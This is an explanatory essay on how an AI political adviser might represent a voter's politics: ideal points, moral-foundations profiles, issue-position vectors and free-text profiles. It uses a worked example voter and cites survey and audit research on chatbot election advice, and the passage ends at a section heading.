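# Representing a Person's Politics for an AI Adviser: Ideal Points, Moral Foundations, Issue Positions and Free Text

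## From a person's politics to an AI's recommendation

An AI political adviser is a program, now usually a chatbot, that helps a person decide how to vote on candidates, ballot measures or policies based on that person's own politics. To do this, it needs a record of those politics, called a representation or profile, which it reads before giving advice. This record may be a paragraph the person just typed, a set of answers to a questionnaire, or a score that a researcher calculated from past votes.

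Before chatbots, voting advice applications did a simpler version of this job. These websites, such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas in the Netherlands, rank parties by comparing their positions on policy statements with a voter's answers. Every voter responds to the same statements, whereas chatbot users choose what to say about their politics. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat facing 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to the chatbot Claude and asked which candidates best fit his values, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?*. Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta, described his politics to ChatGPT mostly with one word when he asked which candidate in the state primary was the most libertarian.

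### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports, from a survey of 5,273 people, that 8% of American adults were using chatbots to find information about the November 2026 US midterm elections in the last weeks before the vote. The share was 11% among those under 50 and 4% among older adults. Most of the people using chatbots this way wanted facts, such as where the candidates stand (76%), but 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote. That means about 3% of adults, some eight million people, were asking for something like advice.

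Surveys that ask broader questions find higher figures. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May planned to seek political information from chatbots. Estimates of use for election information run as high as 40% of adults, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the CITP Blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a summer poll, 11% of adults got information about the government from a chatbot at least daily, but only 7% trusted such information a great deal or quite a bit, the lowest figure for any source listed. In the Netherlands, de León, Votta and colleagues report in *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?* that one in ten of 1,220 citizens thought it likely that they would ask an AI for advice on candidates,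 parties or election issues.

Company logs count conversations rather than people, so their figures look small. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week with Claude, the company's chatbot. Of these, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% of US conversations included a request to say whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting passed 5% on Election Day. Users asked for help choosing much more often in judicial races and on ballot measures, the contests where a person's party is least informative to an adviser.

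Regular users seem more willing to ask. Yale researchers followed about 2,500 people who use chatbots at least weekly, and 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat's report *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study"). When users asked for a pick without giving their views, only the chatbot Grok named a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of such conversations. Once users had described their politics, ChatGPT named one in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. So a profile affects whether the person gets a recommendation at all.

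### The steps from person to advice

Take a made-up voter, Ana, who answers six policy statements on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for).

| Statement | Ana's answer |
|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | +2 |
| Cut immigration | +2 |
| Build more housing near transit | +1 |
| Ban abortion after 12 weeks | −2 |
| Increase police funding | +1 |
| Tax carbon | −1 |

The adviser gets from Ana's politics to a recommendation in five steps. It elicits her views, encodes them in some stored form, fills in the gaps, matches the result to her options, and makes the recommendation. Each step can lose information about her views.

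What an adviser can elicit about a person's politics limits every later step. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) examined 4.30 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them, mostly practical requests for information, drafting or help with documents. Only a small minority of the political exchanges contained an explicit opinion, so an adviser would probably learn very little about Ana's politics from her ordinary chats. It can ask her directly, but the Yale researchers noted, as Asharq Al-Awsat reports, that the questions a model picks affect what users disclose and hence what it later recommends. If the adviser never asks Ana about abortion, it won't learn one of her three strongest views.

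Encoding a person's politics discards whatever the format can't represent. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reproduces part of a conversation in which Adam Johnson, a voter in Morgantown, West Virginia, told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican, but votes for a Democrat or a third party if the Republican candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. He also described himself as "left" on immigration. Recording him as "Republican" would lose both exceptions. A single number on a left-right scale would make him look like a moderate, though he may not hold a moderate position on any issue.

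No profile covers a whole ballot. Ana has given no view on rent control, school bonds or the retention of a county judge, so the model has to fill these gaps by inferring her views from what it has. With a sparse profile, such as a party label or a few demographic facts, the model itself supplies nearly all of the person's politics. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book on AI and democracy, acknowledges that extrapolating from one answer to another can go wrong. It proposes that the AI show the person its guesses and accept corrections, as often as that person's tolerance for error requires. This seems sensible, although someone with a low tolerance would end up reviewing much of the ballot themselves.

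Matching compares the profile with the options, using a rule that may weight issues equally or unequally. Even a perfect record of Ana's politics would not fix missing, wrong or uneven information about the options. Adam Johnson's Democratic candidate for the Senate had published little detail on immigration, and ChatGPT told him that it had avoided assigning her generic party positions. A nonprofit that tests chatbots on voters' questions found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers, and a clear error or misleading claim in 10.9%, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find.

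The last step turns a match into advice, which depends on the chatbot's rules as well as the voter's profile. NPR posed as three different New York voters to five chatbots. All five at first declined to recommend anyone. After two or three prompts, including a plea that the voter was in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini listed candidates to fit the stated preferences. Claude's list gave one name per race, so it didn't show how close the runner-up came.

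The timing of the question also matters. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes an audit in which participants asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions before and after the vote, changing them to the past tense for the second round. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the election and in 34 of 616 after it. Seventeen of the 34 came with the account's memory switched on and seventeen with it off, so memory had no visible effect on how often ChatGPT named someone. These rates are far below Yale's 79%, most likely because the Princeton participants sent a fixed question with one stated priority, while the Yale participants could explain themselves over several turns.

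The candidate who most closely matches a person's views is also not always the best one to vote for. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, wanted to help keep the Republican candidate for mayor out of the top two, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent rather than another candidate. Comparing issue positions can't produce this kind of tactical advice. Another choice at this step is whether the adviser repeats the person's expressed views, as a delegate would, or judges what would serve the person's interests, as a trustee would.

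### Four ways to record Ana

An ideal point is a person's position on one or a few political dimensions, estimated from many yes-or-no choices. It is the most compact of the four representations, and it lets an adviser place voters and politicians on the same scale. Ana would be near the middle of a left-right line, because her views on wages and abortion lean one way and her views on immigration, police and carbon lean the other. A voter with no strong opinions could have the same ideal point.

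A moral-foundations profile is a set of scores for how much a person weighs concerns such as care, loyalty, authority and purity. It is meant to capture the reasons behind political views, in the hope that these will also predict the person's views on issues nobody has asked about. Ana's six answers do not provide these scores, so she would have to fill in a separate questionnaire. She might score high on care, fairly high on authority and low on purity. A model could use those scores to make a reasonable guess about her view on abortion, but it would have little basis for guessing whether she supports building apartments next to a train station.

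An issue-position vector is a list of a person's answers to specific policy statements, one number for each. Voting advice applications use records like this. Ana's vector, (+2, +2, +1, −2, +1, −1), records all six of her answers exactly as she gave them, but not her reasons or her position on any other issue.

A free-text profile describes a person's politics in ordinary language. The person writes it, or someone draws it from an interview. Ana might write: "Wages come first for me. I want less immigration because employers use it to hold down pay, and I'm against a carbon tax because I have to drive to work." An adviser could infer from this that she might accept a carbon tax with a rebate for commuters, which it couldn't infer from the −1 in her vector. But she forgot to mention abortion, housing and the police.

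### Constraint and salience

A missing answer does more damage when a person's view on one issue is a poor predictor of their views on others. The political scientist Philip Converse made "constraint" the standard term for this predictability in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He compared the issue positions of candidates for Congress with those of the general public, and found that the candidates' answers predicted one another much better. A short profile is enough when constraint is high, because a model can usually fill in the missing answers correctly. If a model completes the usual pattern for someone with low constraint, it will describe a more orthodox person than the one it is advising.

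Ana's positions are hard to predict from a party line. Suppose, as a simplification, that Democrats support the minimum wage, housing and carbon tax proposals and oppose the other three, and that Republicans do the reverse. Ana then agrees with each party on three of the six proposals. A model given only her +2 on the minimum wage that predicted the Democratic line on the other five would get two right, housing and abortion.

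Salience is how much an issue counts for a person, as distinct from which side they take. Ana's vector has +2 for both the minimum wage and immigration. If one candidate would raise the wage and leave immigration alone, and the other would do the opposite, those two answers give a tie, and an adviser can break it only by knowing that wages matter more to her. Strength of opinion isn't a safe substitute for salience, because people can hold a firm view on an issue that never decides their vote. Attention varies by issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 60% of adults followed information about inflation and the cost of living very or extremely closely, compared with 24% for abortion.

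A voter can also say which issue matters most without giving a position on it. One question in the Princeton audit included the words "I care most about my cost of living." A person who says this may want price controls or lower taxes, so to recommend a candidate on that basis, a chatbot has to assume which policies the person thinks would help. CITP Blog reports that most of the 34 recommendations after the election favored Democrats, but this alone cannot show whether the tilt came from that assumption or from the candidates' published positions.

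### Fidelity, and what to compare it with

An adviser should be judged by its fidelity, meaning how closely its recommendations match what the person would choose after reading the proposal themselves. Measuring fidelity takes effort because the person has to actually read the proposal and choose. The Yale study recorded whether chatbots recommended candidates but did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate. A person's satisfaction with the advice does not measure fidelity either. Siebelink called his half hour with Claude the most informed voting he had ever done, which may be true, but he did not also work through the 61 candidates unaided to see whom he would have chosen.

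Even a proper agreement rate means little without a baseline, the rate that a much simpler method would reach. Suppose an adviser agrees with a voter on 80 of 100 ballot measures. A coin toss would agree on about 50, but if the voter says yes to 75 of the 100, always answering yes would agree on 75. One way to express the adviser's gain is (A − B) / (1 − B), where A is the adviser's agreement rate and B is the baseline's. Here that is (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.2, meaning that the adviser made a fifth fewer errors than the always-yes rule. If following the recommendations of the voter's party would have scored 85, the adviser did worse than that baseline.

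The choice of baseline depends on the voter. For a loyal partisan, the party line is very hard to beat, and an adviser can score well by knowing only the person's party. For Ana, the party line does no better than a coin flip. A single average over many voters can hide poor advice to people like Ana, because high scores for partisans raise the average.

De León and colleagues report that in a 2025 test by the Dutch data protection authority, chatbots ranked one of two parties, PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, first in more than 56% of cases. One chatbot did so in over 80%. A program that always answered "GroenLinks-PvdA" would be useless, even though it would match every supporter of that party.

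Sometimes an AI adviser is best compared with what people already do. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election cycle. Some used an AI voter guide that drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and others used whatever source they preferred. Those who used the guide chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences. That comparison makes the result encouraging, but agreement on policy is not quite the same as fidelity to the voter, who may knowingly prefer a more honest candidate to one with closer policy views.

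A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, so researchers also need to measure that variation to tell whether personalization has an effect. To test whether ChatGPT's memory of a user changes its answers, the Princeton researchers had each participant ask every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the partisan slant of each answer. CITP Blog reports that before the election, answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other. This is a small effect, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. With memory on, the answers also moved slightly toward the user's own party.

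## Ideal points: from votes in Congress to scores for citizens

Political scientists developed ideal points to study legislatures, where every member has a public record of hundreds of yes-or-no votes. In the early 1980s Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal created NOMINATE, which uses these records to place members who often vote together close to each other on a map. Its best-known version, DW-NOMINATE, scores members of Congress from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). Item response models, which grew out of educational testing, produce similar estimates with simpler mathematics. Researchers now use survey answers to score ordinary citizens in the same way, so an AI adviser could store such a score for a voter.

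### How a position becomes a probability

Both methods assume that people prefer outcomes close to their own position. Call a legislator's ideal point θ. A bill offers a choice between two outcomes: the policy that follows if it passes, at position ζ, and the policy that follows if it fails, at position ψ. In the standard item response model, as Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe it in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, the legislator gets these utilities from the two votes:

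Yes: −(θ − ζ)² + noise

No: −(θ − ψ)² + noise

The noise stands for everything else that affects the vote, such as a favor owed to a colleague. The legislator votes yes if the first utility is larger than the second, so what matters is the difference between them:

−(θ − ζ)² + (θ − ψ)² + noise = (ψ² − ζ²) + 2(ζ − ψ)θ + noise

Both squares contain θ², which cancels out and leaves a straight line in θ. If the noise in this difference follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then:

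P(yes) = Φ(α + βθ), where α = (ψ² − ζ²)/σ and β = 2(ζ − ψ)/σ

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

The number β is the bill's discrimination, meaning how sharply the vote separates left from right. It is large when the two outcomes are far apart or the noise is small. A vote on naming a post office would have a β near zero. A negative β means that people on the left are more likely to vote yes. The number α is the bill's difficulty, which sets the chance that someone at θ = 0 votes yes. The term "difficulty" comes from school testing, but "easiness" would be a better word in this version because a higher α makes a yes more likely.

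Suppose a minimum wage bill would move policy from +0.5 to −0.5, with σ = 1. Then α = 0 and β = −2. A legislator at −1 votes yes with 98% probability, one at 0 with 50%, and one at +1 with 2%. If the bill instead moved policy from +1 to 0, β would stay at −2 but α would be 1, and the legislator at 0 would vote yes with 84% probability. A legislator halfway between the two outcomes always has a 50% chance of voting yes.

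Nobody observes θ, α or β directly, so the software estimates them from the table of votes. It starts with rough guesses, finds the legislators' positions that best explain the votes given the current estimates of the bills' parameters, then updates those parameters given the new positions, and repeats until the estimates barely change. The researcher has to decide which end of the scale to call left. NOMINATE uses a bell-shaped utility curve instead of a squared distance, so θ² does not cancel exactly, but the idea is the same.

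### Why one dimension suits legislators

A single number can convey a lot about a legislator. DW-NOMINATE's first dimension correctly predicts about 83% of votes in Congress, and adding a second dimension raises this only to 85%. Members need majorities to pass anything, which pushes them into stable coalitions that cover many issues. Their personal views are also unusually consistent. *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman 2015) reports a survey of state legislators in which those to the left of the Democratic Party on one issue tended to be to its left on most others.

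Even in Congress, the method can badly misplace members who vote tactically. Seo and colleagues give the example of "the Squad", a group of progressive House Democrats. In November 2021 all six members joined conservative Republicans in opposing an infrastructure bill, to keep up pressure for more spending on childcare, health care and climate. Since α + βθ is a straight line, the chance of a yes vote can only rise or only fall from left to right, so the model can't represent opposition from both ends. Instead, it fits the Squad's votes by placing its members closer to the center. NOMINATE ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69% of Democrats in the 116th House.

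Seo and colleagues fix this by adding a separate term to α + βθ for individual votes that do not fit a member's pattern, with a penalty that keeps the term at zero for nearly all votes. Their version puts Ocasio-Cortez firmly on the party's left because her other votes establish the pattern. An adviser that scored Adam Johnson, the West Virginia Republican who sometimes votes for Democrats to keep out Trump-aligned candidates, would have far fewer choices to work with and might move his score to the left instead of treating those votes as exceptions.

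### How much of a citizen's opinion one line captures

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) tested how well a single left-right line describes ordinary Americans' views. It used a survey in which Broockman asked people the same 13 policy questions in January and late February 2014. Of the 1,137 respondents in the first round, 513 also took part in the second. Most of the answer options described concrete policies, from well to the left of the Democrats to well to the right of the Republicans.

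Their model splits each person's underlying response into three parts:

Response = βθ + ν + ε

The first part, βθ, is ideology, meaning what the person's position on the common left-right line predicts for this question. The second, ν, is idiosyncrasy, a view on this issue that departs from that prediction but is still there six weeks later. The third, ε, is instability, meaning whatever changes between the two rounds. Separating the last two requires asking twice, because in a single survey a conservative's firm support for abortion rights looks the same as a careless answer. Ideology's share for a question is the variance of βθ divided by the total variance of all three parts.

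Averaged over the questions, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 42% and instability for 45%. Adding a second dimension raised ideology's share to 24% and left instability unchanged, so the increase came from variation previously counted as idiosyncrasy. On the issues put to both citizens and state legislators, one dimension explained 15% of the variation among citizens and 55% among legislators.

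If views follow a normal distribution and a yes-or-no question splits the public in half, the average shares imply roughly the following success rates for an adviser.

| What the adviser knows about the person | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Exact position on one dimension | 62% |
| Exact position on two dimensions | 66% |
| Answer to the same question six weeks earlier | 69% |
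| Settled view on that question, free of survey noise | 77% |

So a perfectly measured ideal point would predict a person's answer less well than their own earlier answer to the same question. A real score contains error and would do worse still. The last row also matters for fidelity, because even a complete record of someone's stable views would fail to predict nearly a quarter of their answers. Some of that instability probably comes from careless survey answering, and people may be steadier when they have read a full proposal and are casting a real vote.

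Issues differed widely around these averages. Views on Medicare, taxes, Social Security and health care followed the left-right line most closely. Views on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, but a person's other positions predicted almost nothing about them. An adviser relying on a score would therefore do badly on immigration, even though it could have recorded people's settled views. Opinions about unions were highly unstable and did not follow the left-right line, so neither a score nor a stored answer would help much.

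Ideology explained 23% of the variation among people with above-median political knowledge and 12% among the rest. Instability accounted for 38% in the first group and 51% in the second. The best-fitting line also differed between the groups. Views on guns and unions were the best predictors of other views for the less knowledgeable group, but some of the worst for the more knowledgeable group. A single set of discrimination values for the whole public may therefore misplace the people who know least about politics, who perhaps also need advice most.

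The figures depend on the questions. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged the answers into three categories (left of the status quo, the status quo, and right of it), ideology's share rose to 20%, because people are more consistent about the direction of change than about how far it should go. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one dimension explained 32% of the variation in voters' answers to 46 questions from a large 2022 survey. This figure may be higher because the questions asked only for support or opposition, or because voters have become more consistent since 2014. Other features of the 2014 data raise the estimate of ideology's share. People who stayed for the second round knew more about politics than those who dropped out, and all the issues were prominent. Lauderdale and colleagues would expect ideology to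 explain less, and instability more, on less familiar issues, which fill much of a local ballot.

Their later book on Britain, *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), uses panel surveys to compare three accounts of voters. In the "ideological" account, a few dimensions organize a person's opinions. In the "innocent" account, most people lack meaningful opinions on most issues, except where they copy their party. The book finds some truth in both but argues for the third, "idiosyncratic" account, in which voters hold real opinions in combinations that ideology does not predict. These opinions also affect which party people choose, so an adviser that ignores them would probably mispredict some votes as well as some positions on issues.

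### Ana's score

Ana, the made-up voter, illustrates this loss. Placing her on a left-right line means coding each answer as a number, negative for left and positive for right. Her support for a higher minimum wage becomes −2, and her mild opposition to a carbon tax becomes +1. Housing near transit is best left out here because it divides people within both parties.

| Statement | Ana's answer | Coded left to right | Prediction from her average |
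|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Cut immigration | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Ban abortion after 12 weeks | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Increase police funding | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Tax carbon | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The five coded answers add up to zero, so her average is zero, the same as for someone indifferent to everything. An adviser with only this number would predict indifference on all five issues and miss by an average of 1.6 points out of a possible 2. In the item response model, θ = 0 removes β from the formula, so the chance of a yes is Φ(α). If people at the center split evenly on every statement, that chance would be 50% each time.

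Some real statements are more popular than others, so the adviser could do better than chance on some of them. In the 2016–2018 surveys that Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Moderates*, about 80% of people in the middle of the scale favored raising the minimum wage. The adviser would correctly guess that Ana agrees, but it would guess the same for everyone near the center, and it could not tell that she feels strongly about it.

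Matching her to candidates is even worse. A candidate who rejects each of Ana's positions as firmly as she holds it would be against a higher minimum wage, against cutting immigration, for the abortion ban, against more police funding and for a carbon tax. These positions are coded +2, −2, +2, −1 and −1, which also average zero. The distance between Ana and this candidate on the line is therefore zero, which makes them a perfect match even though they disagree on every issue.

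A proper item response model would weight her answers by discrimination, so her score might be slightly left or right of zero. But neither the score nor its margin of error would distinguish her from a true centrist. In the model that Aldahoul and colleagues fitted to the 2022 survey, the median voter's position had a smaller standard error than a strong partisan's (about 0.18 against 0.22). Survey questions tend to divide people near the middle of the scale, so the model estimates positions there precisely, whether or not those positions describe people's views.

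### The dispute over moderate voters

Whether this matters in practice depends on how many people with middling scores are like Ana. Broockman argues that most are, and that ideal points measure how consistently citizens take one side, not how moderate their policy views are. Someone with strong but mixed views, like Ana, gets a middling score, while a legislator with two mildly conservative views scores at the conservative end.

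The error can also affect judgments about representation. In one of his examples, a majority of a district's five voters takes the liberal side on each of five issues, although every voter also holds some conservative views. A representative who always votes with the majority gets the most liberal score possible and so looks more liberal than every voter in the district. To look more representative, the representative would have to vote against the majority on any two issues. An adviser that matched these voters to candidates by score could recommend a candidate for taking positions that most of them oppose.

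Broockman's repeated survey shows that people have lasting views on individual issues that a single scale does not capture. Defenders of ideal points argue that citizens may have one underlying position, which random error in survey answers hides by weakening the correlations between issues. If random error were the whole explanation, a person's answer should correlate about as weakly with their later answer to the same question as with their answers on other issues. The average correlation was 0.56 for the same issue and only 0.13 across different issues.

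Broockman's survey also measured moderation directly, by offering seven policy options on each issue. Option 3 was the typical Democratic position, 4 was moderate, 5 was the typical Republican position, and the options on either side of these were more extreme. On the typical issue, only 18% of citizens chose the moderate option, and about 45% chose a policy more extreme than either party's. Broockman then estimated ideal points from 21 separate yes-or-no questions. People in the middle of that scale were no more likely to support moderate policies than people at its ends.

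Fowler and colleagues answered that someone who is moderate on every issue can still give a mix of liberal and conservative responses. A person who opposes both a $20 minimum wage and a $5 one gives one conservative answer and one liberal answer, but wants something in between. A moderate's answers follow a predictable pattern. If three questions are ordered from the least to the most popular conservative position, a moderate might answer liberal, liberal, conservative, but should not answer conservative, liberal, liberal.

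They built a model that sorts people into three types by these patterns. "Downsians", named after the economist Anthony Downs, have views that fit the left-right line. "Conversians", named after Philip Converse, have real views that the line describes poorly. "Inattentive" respondents answer each question at random. The model classified 72.8% of more than 285,000 survey respondents as Downsian, 20.7% as Conversian and 6.5% as inattentive.

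Two checks supported this classification. In a 2010 survey, Downsians with middling scores were the group most likely to reject both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15. On questions the model had not used, these centrists also held extreme positions less often than consistent liberals or conservatives, contrary to Broockman's finding. Fowler and colleagues suggest that inattentive people, whose random answers often look extreme, may explain the difference. But the results are not very reassuring for an adviser, because near the center of the scale, the chance that a respondent was a Downsian was only a little above one half in most of the surveys.

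Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, argue that even this is too high. In the model, Downsians can be anywhere along a line, but all Conversians share one set of probabilities. A voter who is liberal on economics and conservative on social issues may fit those probabilities. A voter with the opposite combination then fits neither group, and the model tends to label this person a moderate Downsian.

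To see how often this could happen, they simulated 15,000 people answering 75 questions across 15 issue areas. A third had views in each area that were unrelated to their views in the others. The model still classified three-quarters of this group as Downsians, disproportionately as moderates. They also generated data in which everyone's answers came from the same process, with the same correlations between questions as in the real surveys. The model found about the same share of Downsians as before, so that share isn't good evidence that distinct types of people exist.

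This problem would probably affect Ana. In the 2016–2018 surveys, the Conversian group mostly wanted a higher minimum wage, a ban on late-term abortion and stronger environmental enforcement. Ana shares the first view but supports abortion rights and opposes a carbon tax. Because she doesn't resemble the only kind of unconventional voter the model allows for, it could well classify her as a moderate.

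The reply seriously weakens the 73% figure as a count of people whose views follow from their score, but it does not establish the true number, because the critics chose what their simulated voters were like. They say that settling the matter would take a survey with many issues, moderate options on each, and the same people answering more than once. Fowler and colleagues agree with the critics that someone's past answer to a question predicts their present answer better than their overall ideology does, which is the most useful fact for issue-by-issue advice.

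The dispute also concerns the voters for whom advice could matter most. Fowler and colleagues found that people they classed as moderates or Conversians responded much more to House candidates' ideology, incumbency and experience than liberals and conservatives did.

### Language models and ideal points

To use a voter's score, an adviser also needs one for the candidate or proposal, and a new proposal has no voting record from which to estimate α and β. Language models may help estimate these positions. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) reports a scale built from ChatGPT's pairwise comparisons of senators, which correlated at 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE. Much of that correlation came from the gap between the parties. It was 0.838 among Democrats alone and 0.649 among Republicans. A voter choosing in a primary needs the distinctions within a party, which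 today's models may capture better. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) uses similar paired comparisons to rank government agencies from liberal to conservative.

*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a language model to read a bill's text and give its DW-NOMINATE score, from −1 to +1. An adviser could use such a prompt to place a proposal before anyone votes on it. But the spatial model also needs the position of the policy that stays in force if the bill fails. A centrist might support a fairly left-wing bill if current policy is far to the right.

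Other researchers estimate ideal points for the language models themselves. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) applies item response models to LLMs' answers to political questions. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 language models with 1,327 members of Congress, 16 Supreme Court justices and a national sample of voters, by having the models respond to the same bills, cases and survey questions. The models' scores depended heavily on the role the prompt gave them. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when told to vote as a member of the House, and among the most liberal when told to answer as an ordinary voter. In the voter role, every model scored on the Democratic side.

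The models also took strong positions on particular issues that their averages did not show. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative ones on policing. Overall, though, the models were more consistent than most people. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each answer as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal) and calculated the variance, which is 1 for an even mix and 0 when every answer is on the same side. The median voter had a variance of about 0.79, equivalent to 73% of answers on one side. The models averaged 0.60, equivalent to about 82% on one side and close to the 0.61 of strong partisans.

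That is a reason to be cautious about giving a chatbot only a score and letting it infer the person's other views. Simulated respondents' views are also too closely linked. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real people, but 60–69% among people simulated by language models. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) comes closer to combining the two approaches because it builds simulated people from underlying predispositions, but it is meant to reproduce a public, not to advise a person. Little published work gives a chatbot a real voter's ideal point and compares the resulting advice with that voter's own choices.

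## Moral foundations: questionnaire profiles given to language models

A moral-foundations profile is meant to add the reasons for a person's views, which an ideal point leaves out. If Ana opposes an abortion ban partly because purity matters little to her, an adviser with that information could perhaps predict her views on drug laws or assisted dying without her stating them.

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 to explain why moral judgments differ across cultures. They looked for virtues that many cultures share and that have a plausible evolutionary origin, and arrived at five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They traced care, for example, to the attachment between parents and children, and purity to disgust at contamination. In this theory, everyone is born with a rough version of all five, which upbringing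 and culture then revise.

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, applied the theory to politics and predicted that liberals would rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives would use all five foundations more evenly. They call care and fairness "individualizing" because these protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together. Four studies supported the prediction. In one, people said how much money they would want for acts such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship, and conservatives asked for substantially more than liberals to violate the binding foundations. These were differences of degree, since people across the spectrum considered care and fairness very relevant to right and wrong, and liberals did not dismiss the other three.

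### From answers to scores

The standard questionnaire, which Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Mapping the Moral Domain*, has six scored items per foundation. Three ask how relevant a consideration is when the person decides whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The other three are statements to agree or disagree with, also from 0 to 5. The score for a foundation is the average of the six answers. Here is how Ana and a neighbor might answer the authority items:

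| Authority item (shortened) | Ana | Neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant: someone showed a lack of respect for authority | 4 | 2 |
| Relevant: someone conformed to society's traditions | 1 | 5 |
| Relevant: an action caused chaos or disorder | 5 | 2 |
| Agree: all children need to learn respect for authority | 5 | 3 |
| Agree: men and women have different roles in society | 0 | 5 |
| Agree: as a soldier, I would obey orders I disagreed with | 4 | 2 |
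| **Score** | **3.2** | **3.2** |

Ana cares about order, which fits her support for police funding, while her neighbor cares about tradition. An adviser that stores only each person's average questionnaire scores can't tell them apart.

The averages are also noisy. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, a study protocol that uses the questionnaire, lists internal consistency values from 0.65 for fairness to 0.84 for purity. Values near 1 mean that the six answers behind a score are strongly correlated. Roughly a third of the variation in fairness scores may therefore be noise.

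Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) revised the questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, using data from 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Their main change was to split fairness into equality, which concerns equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns rewards that match merit or contribution. A person can value both, wanting to reward hard work and also reduce inequality. The distinction should help with economic questions, because two people with the same high fairness score might want very different tax systems.

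The revision also drops the relevance questions, which had confused some researchers and made the scores less consistent. People now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The team wrote 116 candidate statements and, over several rounds of surveys, cut them to 36, six for each foundation. People on the left tend to prioritize care and especially equality, according to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*. Both sides value proportionality, so a person's proportionality score alone wouldn't reveal much about their party.

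### How well the scores predict political views

When Graham and colleagues had Americans judge moral statements, the standardized effect of being more conservative was −0.32 on care, −0.43 on fairness and between +0.57 and +0.67 on the binding foundations. An effect of 1 would be close to a perfect link. But the statistical model behind these estimates removes measurement noise, which an adviser can't do for one person. The loyalty statements were especially noisy, with a consistency of 0.24. By the usual correction for noise, the link between ideology and a person's actual loyalty score would be about 0.67 × √0.24, or 0.33.

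*Moral Foundations Predict Perceptions of Moral Permissibility*, a study of American students during the COVID-19 pandemic, found correlations of similar size with conservatism, 0.30 for the binding foundations and −0.16 for the individualizing ones. A correlation of 0.30 means that ideology accounts for about 9% of the variance in people's scores.

The scores have to predict positions on issues to be useful for advice on ballot measures. Atari and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Sena Koleva and others, in which the original questionnaire predicted people's stances on "culture war" issues even after accounting for their ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics. This is good evidence that a profile contains information that a party label doesn't. Atari and colleagues also report that their revised questionnaire predicts better than the original.

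Even a real improvement over ideology can be small. Suppose a moral score has a correlation of 0.3 with people's underlying views on an issue that splits the public in half. It would predict a person's side correctly about 60% of the time, slightly less often than the 62% for a perfectly measured ideal point. Moral scores should do best on culture-war issues, so their predictions on other issues would probably be weaker.

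### Whether morals or politics come first

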